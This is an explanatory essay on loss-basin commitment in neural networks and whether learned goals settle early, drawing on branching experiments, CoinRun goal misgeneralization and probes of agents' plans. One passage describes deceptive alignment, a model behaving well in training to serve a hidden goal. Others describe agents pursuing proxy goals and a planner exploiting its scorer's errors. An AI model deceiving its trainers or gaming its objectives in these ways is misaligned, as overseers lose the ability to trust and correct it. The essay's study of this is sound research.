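# Does early commitment to a loss basin mean that a network's goals are settled early?

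## Loss basins and learned goals: the background

A loss basin is a region of weight settings in which a neural network makes few errors on its training data. Early in training, a network often settles into one such region, and the randomness of later training no longer moves it to another. A learned goal is the outcome that a trained system's behaviour steers towards in both familiar and new situations. Some arguments in AI safety depend on whether a system's goals form early, and some people have taken early settling into a basin as evidence that they do form early.

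### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. For a given arrangement of layers, the weights determine what the network computes. ResNet-20, a small image classifier common in research, has about 270,000 weights, while large language models have billions.

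Training changes a network's weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training data. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent. The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of all the weights. If a network had only two weights, one could draw the landscape as hilly ground and training as a walk downhill. Real landscapes have one dimension for each weight.

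The starting weights and the order of the training examples are random, and image classifiers often train on randomly cropped or flipped pictures. A random seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so a new seed gives a new run with the same data, architecture and objective. Fixing the seed removes most of the variation, but not always all of it. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) list small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic among the sources of randomness.

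A language model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. Preference training then adjusts it towards answers that people, or models standing in for people, rate more highly. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a numerical reward for the results. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, point out that developers design some of these stages specifically to shape the values a model will act on. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international expert report of that name, describes improvements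 in capability as coming increasingly from refinement after the initial training. For a language model, "early in training" could therefore mean early in pretraining or early in a later stage, and the stages do not all use the same loss.

### Barriers and basins

Take two trained networks, A and B, with the same architecture, and treat each as a long list of weights. For any number α between 0 and 1, αA + (1−α)B is a third network, each of whose weights is a mixture of the corresponding weights in A and B. As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture travels in a straight line from B to A. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss on that line, above the weighted average of the two networks' own losses:

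barrier(A, B) = max over α in [0, 1] of { L(αA + (1−α)B) − [αL(A) + (1−α)L(B)] }

Here L is the loss. If A and B each have a loss of 0.1 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 2.1, the barrier is at least 2.0.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues gave the barrier this form in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) had earlier subtracted the plain average of the two endpoints, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. If the loss climbs steadily from 0.1 at one network to 0.3 at the other, the weighted formula gives a barrier of zero, while the plain average gives 0.1 even though there is no hill between them. The two versions agree when the endpoint losses are about equal, and Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) still use the plain average under that condition in *BUMP*. They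 also note that the peak usually lies near the midpoint. Entezari and colleagues measured the loss only at the midpoint (α = ½), after finding that a full search changed the result by less than 0.0001.

Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is about zero. Measured loss is noisy, so "about zero" needs a threshold. The usual choice, according to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), is the expected noise in the estimate of the loss. Frankle and colleagues measured the classification error rate and counted a rise of less than 2 per cent as no barrier.

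The word "linearly" matters here because researchers have found curved paths of low loss between networks that a high barrier separates on the straight line. Kwok and colleagues cite work suggesting that such paths may join most or all minima. If curved paths counted, nearly every pair of trained networks would be connected, and the term would not distinguish one pair from another. The straight line also matters in practice, because averaging the weights of two networks produces a good network only if the loss stays low between them.

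A basin is a region of low loss whose networks are linearly mode connected with one another. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) defines it more strictly, as a convex set of weights (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) on which the loss is nearly constant and outside which it rises. A clear barrier on the line between two networks shows that they lie in different convex basins. The absence of a barrier is weaker evidence that they share one, because the line covers only a tiny part of a space with very many dimensions, and Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that they need extra assumptions to draw that conclusion.

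Basins are also relative to a loss and a dataset, so a claim that two networks share a basin needs to specify the data. Two classifiers might have no barrier between them when the loss is measured on photographs, but a high one when it is measured on sketches.

### Permutation symmetry

Two networks can compute the same function even if a loss barrier separates them. One reason is permutation symmetry, which means that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) sets out the algebra. A layer turns its input z into σ(Wz + b), where W holds the weights, b is a list of constants, and σ acts on each neuron separately. Reordering the layer's neurons with a permutation matrix P changes W to PW and b to Pb, so the layer produces the same outputs in a new order. Multiplying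 the next layer's weights on the right by the transpose of P undoes the reordering and leaves the final output unchanged.

A layer of d neurons can be ordered in d! ways, and the counts multiply across layers. Ainsworth and colleagues count 10^3498 equivalent arrangements for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, and 10^55109 for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons give the same answer to every input, but they can lie far apart in weight space, with high loss on the line between them.

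Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in neuron order account for most barriers, and that in wide enough networks a suitable reordering would bring nearly all the solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds into one basin. Ainsworth and colleagues then found reorderings that removed the barrier between independently trained image classifiers, though only for some architectures and, as Kiss and colleagues stress, at many times the normal width. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed, without ordinary training, a pair of solutions that no reordering could connect. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), widening the networks without any reordering was enough for their average to perform as well as the originals. The size of a barrier therefore depends on neuron order and network width as well as on what the two networks have learned.

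### The branching experiment

The standard way to find out when a network settles into a basin comes from Frankle and colleagues, who named it instability analysis. It amounts to branching a training run:

1. Give a network random starting weights.
2. Train it for k steps.
3. Make two copies of the partly trained network.
4. Train both copies to the end, each with its own random order of examples and its own random alterations of the images.
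5. Measure the barrier between the two finished networks.
6. Repeat for many values of k.

Basin commitment is the point in training after which copies of the network, once fully trained, end up in the same basin. This point must exist because copies made at the last step are identical. The experiment measures how early it comes.

Frankle and colleagues averaged over three starting points and three pairs of runs from each, and evaluated 30 evenly spaced mixtures along every line. They recognized that a falling barrier might reflect only the shorter training time, since copies made later have fewer steps left to drift apart. As a control, they also trained every pair of copies for the full number of steps, whatever the value of k.

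Kwok and colleagues instead train both copies on the same examples in the same order, and nudge the weights of one copy once, at the moment of branching. Any later divergence must come from that nudge. Ordinary training noise disturbs the copies at every step, which makes it harder to trace a divergence to a particular time. The researchers can also make the nudge much smaller or larger than normal training noise, which lets them measure how stable the network is at each point in training.

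Frankle and colleagues' procedure leaves the choice of comparison in step 5 open. They used the barrier, but any function of the two finished networks would work, including a measure of what the networks do in situations absent from training.

### CoinRun and learned goals

Talking about a trained system's goals becomes useful when we consider what it does in new situations, and the best-known early demonstration used a simple video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well game-playing agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and enemies in between. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and the only reward comes from the coin.

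In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels of this kind, with the coin always against the right-hand wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places, which made the levels out of distribution, or unlike the training data. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Running right was a proxy that matched the intended objective throughout training, and the agents kept pursuing it when it no longer did.

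Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, training an agent on 100,000 levels and testing it on 50,000 others with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A policy that only moved or jumped rightwards at random collected it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lay in its way. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one recorded level, the agent jumps against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

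The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply running right. To separate the two explanations, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the wall. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going. The agent's critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training, had learned something different. Across 950 images, its estimates were highest near the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. In the levels with the open wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and the agent ran past that point. Different components can therefore track different proxies even in a toy system, so it is risky to infer "the goal" from any one of them.

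When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also report that the misdirected behaviour was consistent across random seeds, which suggests that the goal depended more on the data and on training's general tendency to favour simple features than on the accidents of a particular run. But all of these tests used fully trained agents, so they do not show when in training the habit of running right took hold. More recent work predicts goals from the training history. Brown and Young do this for agents that learn one or two tasks in sequence.

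### The question

Moving the coin is enough to reveal a goal like the CoinRun agent's. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal of its own. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk, explains that nobody can tell such a model from a well-intentioned one by watching its behaviour in training. Whether training would produce such a model may depend on whether the model acquires its goals before or after it understands its situation, which is why the timing of goals has drawn attention.

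Branching experiments measure when a network commits to a loss basin, and for some image classifiers this happens within the first few per cent of training. The question is whether the network's goal is also settled by then.

The answer affects how far developers can trust early checks and early interventions. If goals were settled early, a developer could examine a partly trained model, expect the result to hold for the finished one, and correct a bad goal before using most of the training compute. Correcting a goal late in training would be harder. If goals can still change after the network commits to a basin, a model that passes an early check may need checking again after every later stage, and a good goal learned early may not last.

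## When training commits to a basin, and relative to what

Frankle and colleagues made the first measurements of basin commitment by branching the training of five image classifiers. They trained the classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (more than a million photographs in a thousand categories). The table gives the earliest branching point from which copies of each network finished in the same basin, judged by the error rate on test images. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

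| Network | Dataset | Point of commitment | Share of training | Judged on the training images instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | step 0 | 0% | the same |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | the same |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | the same |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | later |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | not within the range tested |

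For every network except LeNet, training noise alone completely separated copies made at step 0. Somewhere on the line between them, the error rate rose to the level of random guessing. For LeNet, it rose by less than a percentage point. LeNet has 266,000 weights and ResNet-20 has 274,000, so the number of weights doesn't explain the difference. LeNet had committed to its basin while its weights were still random, so a network can commit to a basin before it has learned anything.

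At the other end of the range, ResNet-50 took a fifth of its training to commit, which is early only in a loose sense. The timing also changed when Frankle and colleagues trained a network to the end, removed most of its weights, smallest first, and rewound the rest to their values at an early step. The thinned ResNet-50 committed at epoch 5 rather than 18, and the thinned ResNet-20 at step 500 rather than 2,000. Networks thinned at random never committed at these sizes, again except for LeNet.

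### Learning after commitment

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, studied what else changes while a network commits to a basin. Along with the barrier, they tracked the neural tangent kernel. For any two images, the kernel measures how much a weight change that alters the network's output on one would also alter its output on the other. It is a rough guide to which images the network treats as similar.

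In ResNet-20, the barrier between copies fell almost to zero within two or three epochs out of 200. The kernel changed quickly over the same period, then kept changing at a slower, steady pace. To test whether these slower changes mattered, the researchers trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch and then replaced it with its linear approximation, which froze the kernel for the rest of training. Freezing after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of freezing at the start, but they had to wait until somewhere between epoch 30 and epoch 90 to match a fully trained network. So what the network treated as similar kept changing in useful ways for at least ten times as long as commitment took.

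Copies that shared a basin also disagreed about some test images, and they disagreed less the later they had separated. Fort and colleagues used a constant learning rate (the size of each training step) and trained until the distances between copies levelled off, so a shorter training time after separation doesn't explain this trend.

The local loss landscape shows no obvious sign of when a run commits to a basin. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) includes a 2022 study by Yunis and colleagues, who found that the endpoints of several runs span a high-dimensional convex region of low loss. Simple measures of convexity showed no clear change at the point where later runs would converge on that region. For now, the dependable way to find when a run commits is to finish training the copies and compare them.

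Commitment also concerns where copies end up relative to one another, and a single run can keep moving in ways that matter. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* reports on a network trained from scratch on chest X-rays until it began to overfit. There was a small barrier between the best checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and the final one from the same run.

### A single nudge

Kwok and colleagues ran their version of the branching experiment, with identical noise and a single nudge, mainly on ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Training lasted 25,000 steps, and the learning rate rose over the first 2 per cent and then declined.

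They tried two kinds of nudge. One was an extra gradient step on a random batch of images, rescaled to a chosen size. The other was random noise spread over all the layers in proportion to the scale of their starting weights. They measured the size of each nudge as a fraction of the network's scale at the start of training.

At step 0, a gradient nudge of 0.01 per cent of that scale produced a large barrier between the finished networks. The researchers then nudged fewer of the weights and found that changing a single one was enough. The same nudges produced much smaller barriers when applied 0.5 per cent of the way through training, at about step 125. Halfway through training, only very large nudges, at 10 per cent of the starting scale, still left a barrier.

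Stability therefore kept increasing long after the network would have counted as committed in a standard branching experiment. The direction of the nudge also came to matter. At the start, both kinds of nudge led to high barriers, but later the network withstood random noise better than a gradient nudge of the same size. Kwok and colleagues warn that results obtained with training noise may not carry over to other disturbances.

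The training settings shifted these thresholds. A longer learning-rate warm-up, larger batches, and a wider and shallower network all increased stability. The Adam optimizer (a common variant of gradient descent) and weight decay (which continually shrinks the weights) both reduced it. Even combining the wide network with the long warm-up did not remove the barriers caused by nudges at step 0.

*The Butterfly Effect* takes its title from chaos theory, in which small differences typically grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in the barrier and in the distance between the weights, and found it in neither. Training resembles a chaotic system in its sensitivity to tiny early differences, but the mechanism behind that sensitivity is still unknown.

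### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuned copies of a pretrained image classifier largely stay in the same basin, as might be expected, since they start from weights that are already trained. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* tested this by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on chest X-rays and, separately, on photographs, clip art and quick drawings of everyday objects. Two copies fine-tuned on the same data generally had no barrier between them, while two networks trained on that data from scratch had a clear barrier, even when they began from the same random weights.

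They also checked the fine-tuned pairs against their stricter definition of a basin. For the photographs, test error averaged 21.1 per cent across the region containing both solutions, and points in the region differed from that figure by less than 0.4 percentage points on average. The pairs trained from scratch did not share a basin under any reasonable tolerance.

Kwok and colleagues' nudges had more mixed results. When they pretrained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred categories, and then fine-tuned them on the other, the networks were generally more stable than ones trained from scratch. Most of the benefit came from long pretraining. A checkpoint from 0.24 per cent of the way through pretraining behaved much like a network with random weights. Networks moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 were also more stable than those moved the other way.

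In language models, more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Kwok and colleagues studied MultiBERT, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 on five language tasks. The final checkpoint led to the largest barriers on two of these tasks: QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Fine-tuning from the final checkpoint still gave the best accuracy, reaching 91 per cent on QNLI, against 84 per cent from the earliest checkpoint.

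The researchers saw the same tendency in OLMo, an open language model with about a billion weights, when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. They speculate that a heavily pretrained model may have overfitted its pretraining text and become brittle. In the image classifiers trained from scratch, copies whose weights lay further apart had higher barriers, but distance and barrier had little or no correlation in the fine-tuned language models, so the distance between two models' weights can't replace measuring the loss between them.

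### Confinement without a loss barrier

Curved paths of low loss connect many basins that are separated by higher loss along a straight line, but ordinary training rarely follows these paths. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) attribute this to the interaction between training noise and curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises on either side of the path.

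Their toy model is a valley with a level floor and walls that are steeper in some places than in others. Let y be the position along the valley and x the distance from its centre line. The loss is

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

where g(y) is the steepness of the walls at y. Along the centre line the loss is zero everywhere, so without noise nothing pushes a network sitting there in either direction. The effect of noise follows in three steps:

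1. Noise of strength T jostles the network from side to side. Steep walls keep the jostling small, so the average of x² at position y is T/g(y).
2. Away from the centre line, the loss does have a slope along the valley, equal to ½ g′(y) x², where g′(y) is the rate at which the walls steepen.
3. Averaged over the jostling, this slope is (T/2) · g′(y)/g(y), and training moves against it, towards the part of the valley with gentler walls.

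The network behaves as if the loss had an extra term, (T/2) ln g(y), that penalizes narrow places. (Di Carlo and colleagues' equation lacks the factor of one half, which doesn't affect the argument.) T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The push away from narrow places is called entropic, by analogy with physics, because it comes from random motion and vanishes when the noise does.

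To look for this push in real networks, the researchers trained image classifiers from different random seeds and used an existing algorithm to find curved low-loss paths between them. The curvature of the loss rose sharply away from the ends of these paths. They then placed networks partway along a path and resumed training, moving the weights back onto the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, and drifted faster with small batches and high learning rates. Close to the end, they drifted toward it even though the loss was rising slightly.

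Without the repeated correction, training drifted off the path in other directions. The experiment therefore shows a force along particular paths, but it does not show that the network is confined in every direction. Di Carlo and colleagues describe crossing such a barrier as extremely unlikely rather than impossible, and acknowledge that their method for finding paths may favour certain kinds.

They also repeated Frankle and colleagues' branching experiment while measuring curvature. Copies of a ResNet-20 that branched late enough to have no bump in loss on the straight line between them could still have a bump in curvature there. Two copies can therefore share a basin by the usual test even though noisy training would be unlikely to carry one to the other. The loss barrier alone doesn't fully explain what keeps a network in place.

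### Counting basins

Permutation symmetry raises a different problem. If two basins differ only in neuron order, a network behaves the same in either one. Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barriers between very wide networks by reordering their neurons, but Kiss and colleagues found that barriers between ResNet-20s of normal and double width remained large even after reordering.

Kwok and colleagues checked whether their nudges had merely shuffled the neurons. They applied one of Ainsworth and colleagues' matching algorithms to the finished copies, and it did not lower the barriers. This is not conclusive, because the algorithm may miss the best reordering. But it does lower barriers to some degree between networks with different random starting weights, even though their neurons have no shared history, and Kwok and colleagues' copies had started with the same neurons in the same places.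 On a measure that ignores neuron order, the copies' internal responses to images also differed more when the barrier between them was higher. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the nudges probably produced real differences in function. We would need separate evidence to know whether such differences extend to how networks generalize.

Two papers from 2026 make basins still harder to count. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies symmetries that hold only on the data a network receives. Suppose a designer makes two neurons different by cutting one off from one pixel. If neighbouring pixels nearly always predict the missing one, the cut-off neuron can reconstruct it, and the two neurons can still swap roles. The architecture has no exact symmetry, but on realistic images it behaves almost as if it did. On unusual images, the neighbours might no longer predict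 the missing pixel, and two arrangements that were interchangeable in training could then give different answers. Whether two solutions count as copies of each other therefore depends on the inputs used to compare them.

The other paper, *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, concerns networks with no shared training. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) summarizes the usual view that a low-loss straight line between two networks typically requires either a shared early stretch of training or a reordering of neurons. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports an exception in very wide networks. At 32 times the normal width, the average of two separately trained ResNet-20s was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals, with no reordering. Yet the loss stayed high on the line between them until the researchers rescaled the networks' outputs, which changes how confident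 the predictions are but not which category ranks first. Whether the two networks share a basin therefore depends on whether one measures accuracy or uncorrected loss.

### What commitment is relative to

It follows that "this network has committed to a basin" is an incomplete statement until someone specifies how they tested it.

A claim about when a network commits to a basin needs to specify the loss and the data. ResNet-50 committed at epoch 18 when measured by its errors on test images, and later when measured by its errors on training images. The claim also needs to specify the barrier threshold, because a barrier that falls gradually crosses a strict threshold later than a lenient one.

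The size of the disturbance matters even more. With ordinary training noise, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 commits after about 3 per cent of training. With one tiny nudge, most of the sensitivity is gone after 0.5 per cent, but with a nudge of 10 per cent of the starting scale, some sensitivity remains after 50 per cent. These figures are only roughly comparable, because Frankle and Kwok used somewhat different versions of the network and different training schedules. But those differences are too small to explain a hundredfold range, which suggests that commitment comes in degrees and that any single date for it applies only to one chosen level of disturbance.

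The learning rate affects both how easily copies separate and how strongly curvature confines them, but some evidence suggests that commitment survives a change in the schedule. When Frankle and colleagues gave every pair of copies the full number of training steps, they also restarted the learning rate from its initial value, and the results for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 did not change. They tested only a return to the original learning rate, so a later stage of training at a higher rate would need its own test.

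All these experiments measure stability against disturbances that are random or happen once. A new training objective instead pushes the weights in a consistent direction at every step. A network that stays in its basin under such disturbances might still move steadily out of it once the objective changes.

A small example shows how completely the two can come apart. Take a network with only two weights, u and v, and train it in two stages:

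- First stage: L₁ = u²
- Second stage: L₂ = u² + (v² − 1)²

The first loss ignores v, so every setting with u = 0 is equally good, and all of these settings lie in one basin. Any two copies will finish the first stage in that basin, whatever the noise. The second loss has two separate lowest points, at v = 1 and v = −1, both with u = 0. Halfway between them, at v = 0, the second loss is 1, so the barrier is 1, whereas under the first loss it was zero. A network that finishes the first stage with v close to zero could end up at either point in the second stage, depending on a slight nudge. Such a network is fully committed to a basin of the first loss, but its basin under the second is still undecided.

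Real networks sometimes behave better than this. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, the researchers compared copies of a pretrained network fine-tuned on different kinds of picture. They took one copy fine-tuned on photographs and another fine-tuned on quick drawings, and tested mixtures of their weights on clip art. Accuracy rose towards the middle of the line between the two copies instead of falling, and the researchers concluded that all the fine-tuned networks lay in one basin. Pretraining had evidently taken the network to a region that suited several later datasets. But the later tasks were similar, with the same 345 categories of object and the same type of loss.

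The MultiBERT results are less reassuring. Kwok and colleagues found that even after two million steps of pretraining, a nudge during fine-tuning could still change which basin of the fine-tuning loss the model ended up in. For QNLI and RTE, the basin was less settled after two million steps than after 20,000. They did not branch the pretraining run, so we can't tell from their experiment when the model committed to a basin of the pretraining loss.

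A language model that goes through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning therefore has no single moment when it commits to a basin. Each stage needs its own branching experiment, with the barrier measured on that stage's loss. Reinforcement learning is harder to test because the model's own actions generate much of its training data, so the data and the loss landscape change as the weights change. To measure a barrier there, researchers must first fix a set of situations on which to compare the copies, and the result will depend on the set chosen.

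## What it would mean for a goal to be settled early

Researchers could branch a training run and compare the finished copies by their goals instead of by the loss barrier between them. They would first have to decide what counts as a goal. The literature uses the word for a pattern of choices, for an internal representation that drives choices, and for an objective that a system plans towards. A network can have one of these without the others, and they may form at different times.

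### Choices, representations and planned objectives

A pattern of choices is the easiest of these to observe. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call it the behavioural objective, the objective a system appears to optimize, judging by what it does. They point out that even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. A pattern becomes informative when a short description of it predicts choices nobody has looked at yet.

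Brown and Young ran a test of this kind on maze agents they had trained to reach objects of a particular colour and shape. They placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that were new to every agent. They fitted a single score for each object using three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object would be chosen more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time, although nothing in training had required the agents' choices between unfamiliar objects to be consistent.

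An internal representation of a goal is harder to find. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a goal as a mental state that directs behaviour towards actions likely to achieve it and away from others. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for such a state in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

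Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. A channel here is a grid of activations, the numbers that neurons pass on. When they replaced these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the most likely move at a fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising one activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent towards a spot they chose.

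The channels mark where the cheese is, but whether the agent goes there depended partly on the maze. Three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. An agent could therefore keep its cheese channels throughout training while its preference between the cheese and the corner changed. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* allows for this by separating a model's drives from the priorities that determine which drive prevails.

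*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines planning towards a goal as consistently selecting behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues use a narrower term, mesa-objective, for the objective a trained network uses to score options when it searches through them internally. They stress that a trained network may not have one.

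In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found evidence that an agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. For each square of the board, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the network's activations) could predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, or the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to favour the long one. Depending on the layer edited, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, and pushed a box along the long route in 56 to 81 per cent. Random edits of similar size did much worse. In all the successful cases the agent still solved the level, so the edits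 had changed its plan without changing its objective. Identifying a network's plans is therefore different from identifying its objective.

Even a system that plans can have a pattern of choices that doesn't match its inner objective. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) gives the example of a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the plan with the lowest risk. Its choices depend on the plans the language model proposes as well as on the scoring. With enough proposals, Belrose and Pope expect it to pick plans that exploit the scorer's mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

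Belrose and Pope hold that talk of goals is only a way of classifying behaviour. *From personas to intentions* argues instead that two systems can behave identically on almost every ordinary input and still pursue different objectives. This disagreement is smaller than it looks for questions of timing, because if the objectives ever lead to different actions, someone who cares only about behaviour must also count those rare situations as part of the pattern of behaviour.

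### What tests of goals can reach

Behavioural tests measure the pattern of choices, and they can distinguish candidate goals only in situations where those goals would lead to different choices. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese there, so the mouse's wandering is not evidence that it doesn't want any. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and that an agent with a bad goal may behave well when that is useful to it.

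Probes show what information one can extract from a network, which may differ from what the network uses. Arghal and colleagues had an open language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a grid to a goal square. Their probe could locate the goal from a single layer to within two squares on average. But the model's moves did not change when they altered activations one layer at a time at the positions the probe had read. To change the moves, they had to alter every layer at once.

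Arghal and colleagues also used the decoded map to reinterpret the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of its suboptimal moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been correct, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a weak goal. This evidence is only suggestive, because the true grid accounted for the model's moves overall better than the decoded map did. To show that a representation drives behaviour, researchers need to edit it and see the behaviour change, as Mini and Bush did. Identifying a planned objective requires evidence of planning and situations in which different objectives would call for different plans.

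All these tests also depend on how finely one describes the goal. An agent might settle early on heading for doors and much later on which colour of door to prefer. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Researchers can say when a goal settled without solving that problem, but they need to state the readout they used, just as they need to state the loss when dating a basin.

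A readout can also be too narrow. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a language model that researchers had trained to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. Measuring only how often the model added chocolate would reveal little about that motivation.

### Networks that do not plan yet

In 2022, Ngo and colleagues considered it an open question how much networks without an explicit model of their environment plan implicitly. Bush and colleagues' agent is such a network, and they could roughly date when it started planning. They examined checkpoints at every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time to think only once the probes could read its plans well. Current language models also show signs of planning.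 Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes internal patterns in the company's model Claude that hold concepts Claude hasn't written down, and The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that swapping one of these patterns changed the ending of a planned rhyme.

An agent that does not yet plan has no objective that it plans toward, but it can still have consistent preferences or representations that steer it. Mini and colleagues found such representations in a maze-solving network without showing that the network plans.

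A network can be *committed* to a planned objective before it is able to plan, because goal commitment concerns the finished system. Suppose that every copy of one checkpoint eventually learns to plan towards red objects, and every copy of another learns to plan towards doors. The objectives were then settled before any of the networks had them, so a developer who searched either checkpoint for its objective wouldn't find one yet. There is a precedent in the weights, since LeNet committed to a loss basin before it had learned anything.

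### The claims within path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. They divide it into eight claims, which they suspect are correlated but which could vary separately. Six of them apply directly to goals:

| Claim | What it would mean for a goal |
|---|---|
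| Variance across runs | Runs that differ only in their random seed finish with different goals. |
| Distinct clusters | The finished goals fall into a few separate kinds, with nothing in between. |
| Stability of clusters | A run enters one cluster early and stays there. A small nudge fades, while a strong one moves the run to another cluster for good. |
| Predictive power of the half-trained model | Someone who inspects a run midway can tell which goal it will finish with. |
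| Sensitivity to early interventions | A few special examples or a little human feedback early in training changes the final goal. |
| Survival of circuits | The parts of the network that drive the goal early in training still do so at the end. |

One of the remaining two claims concerns small changes to the training set-up, such as the differences between two laboratories. The other concerns whether one can tell which final model is more likely without following the order in which a network learns things. Stability of clusters comes closest to basin commitment, and Hebbar and Hubinger describe it in terms of valleys and ridges.

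In the terms of the table, a training process could have almost no variance across runs and still be highly sensitive to early interventions. A commenter under their post described a small network trained on toy data, with an added penalty that pushed weights towards zero for about the first 100 steps. The network learned a different boundary between its two classes than it did without the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended. The commenter argued that nearly all random seeds could lead to one result even though a simple early intervention leads to another. Someone else accepted this but declined to call it path dependence, since the path would make no difference under ordinary training.

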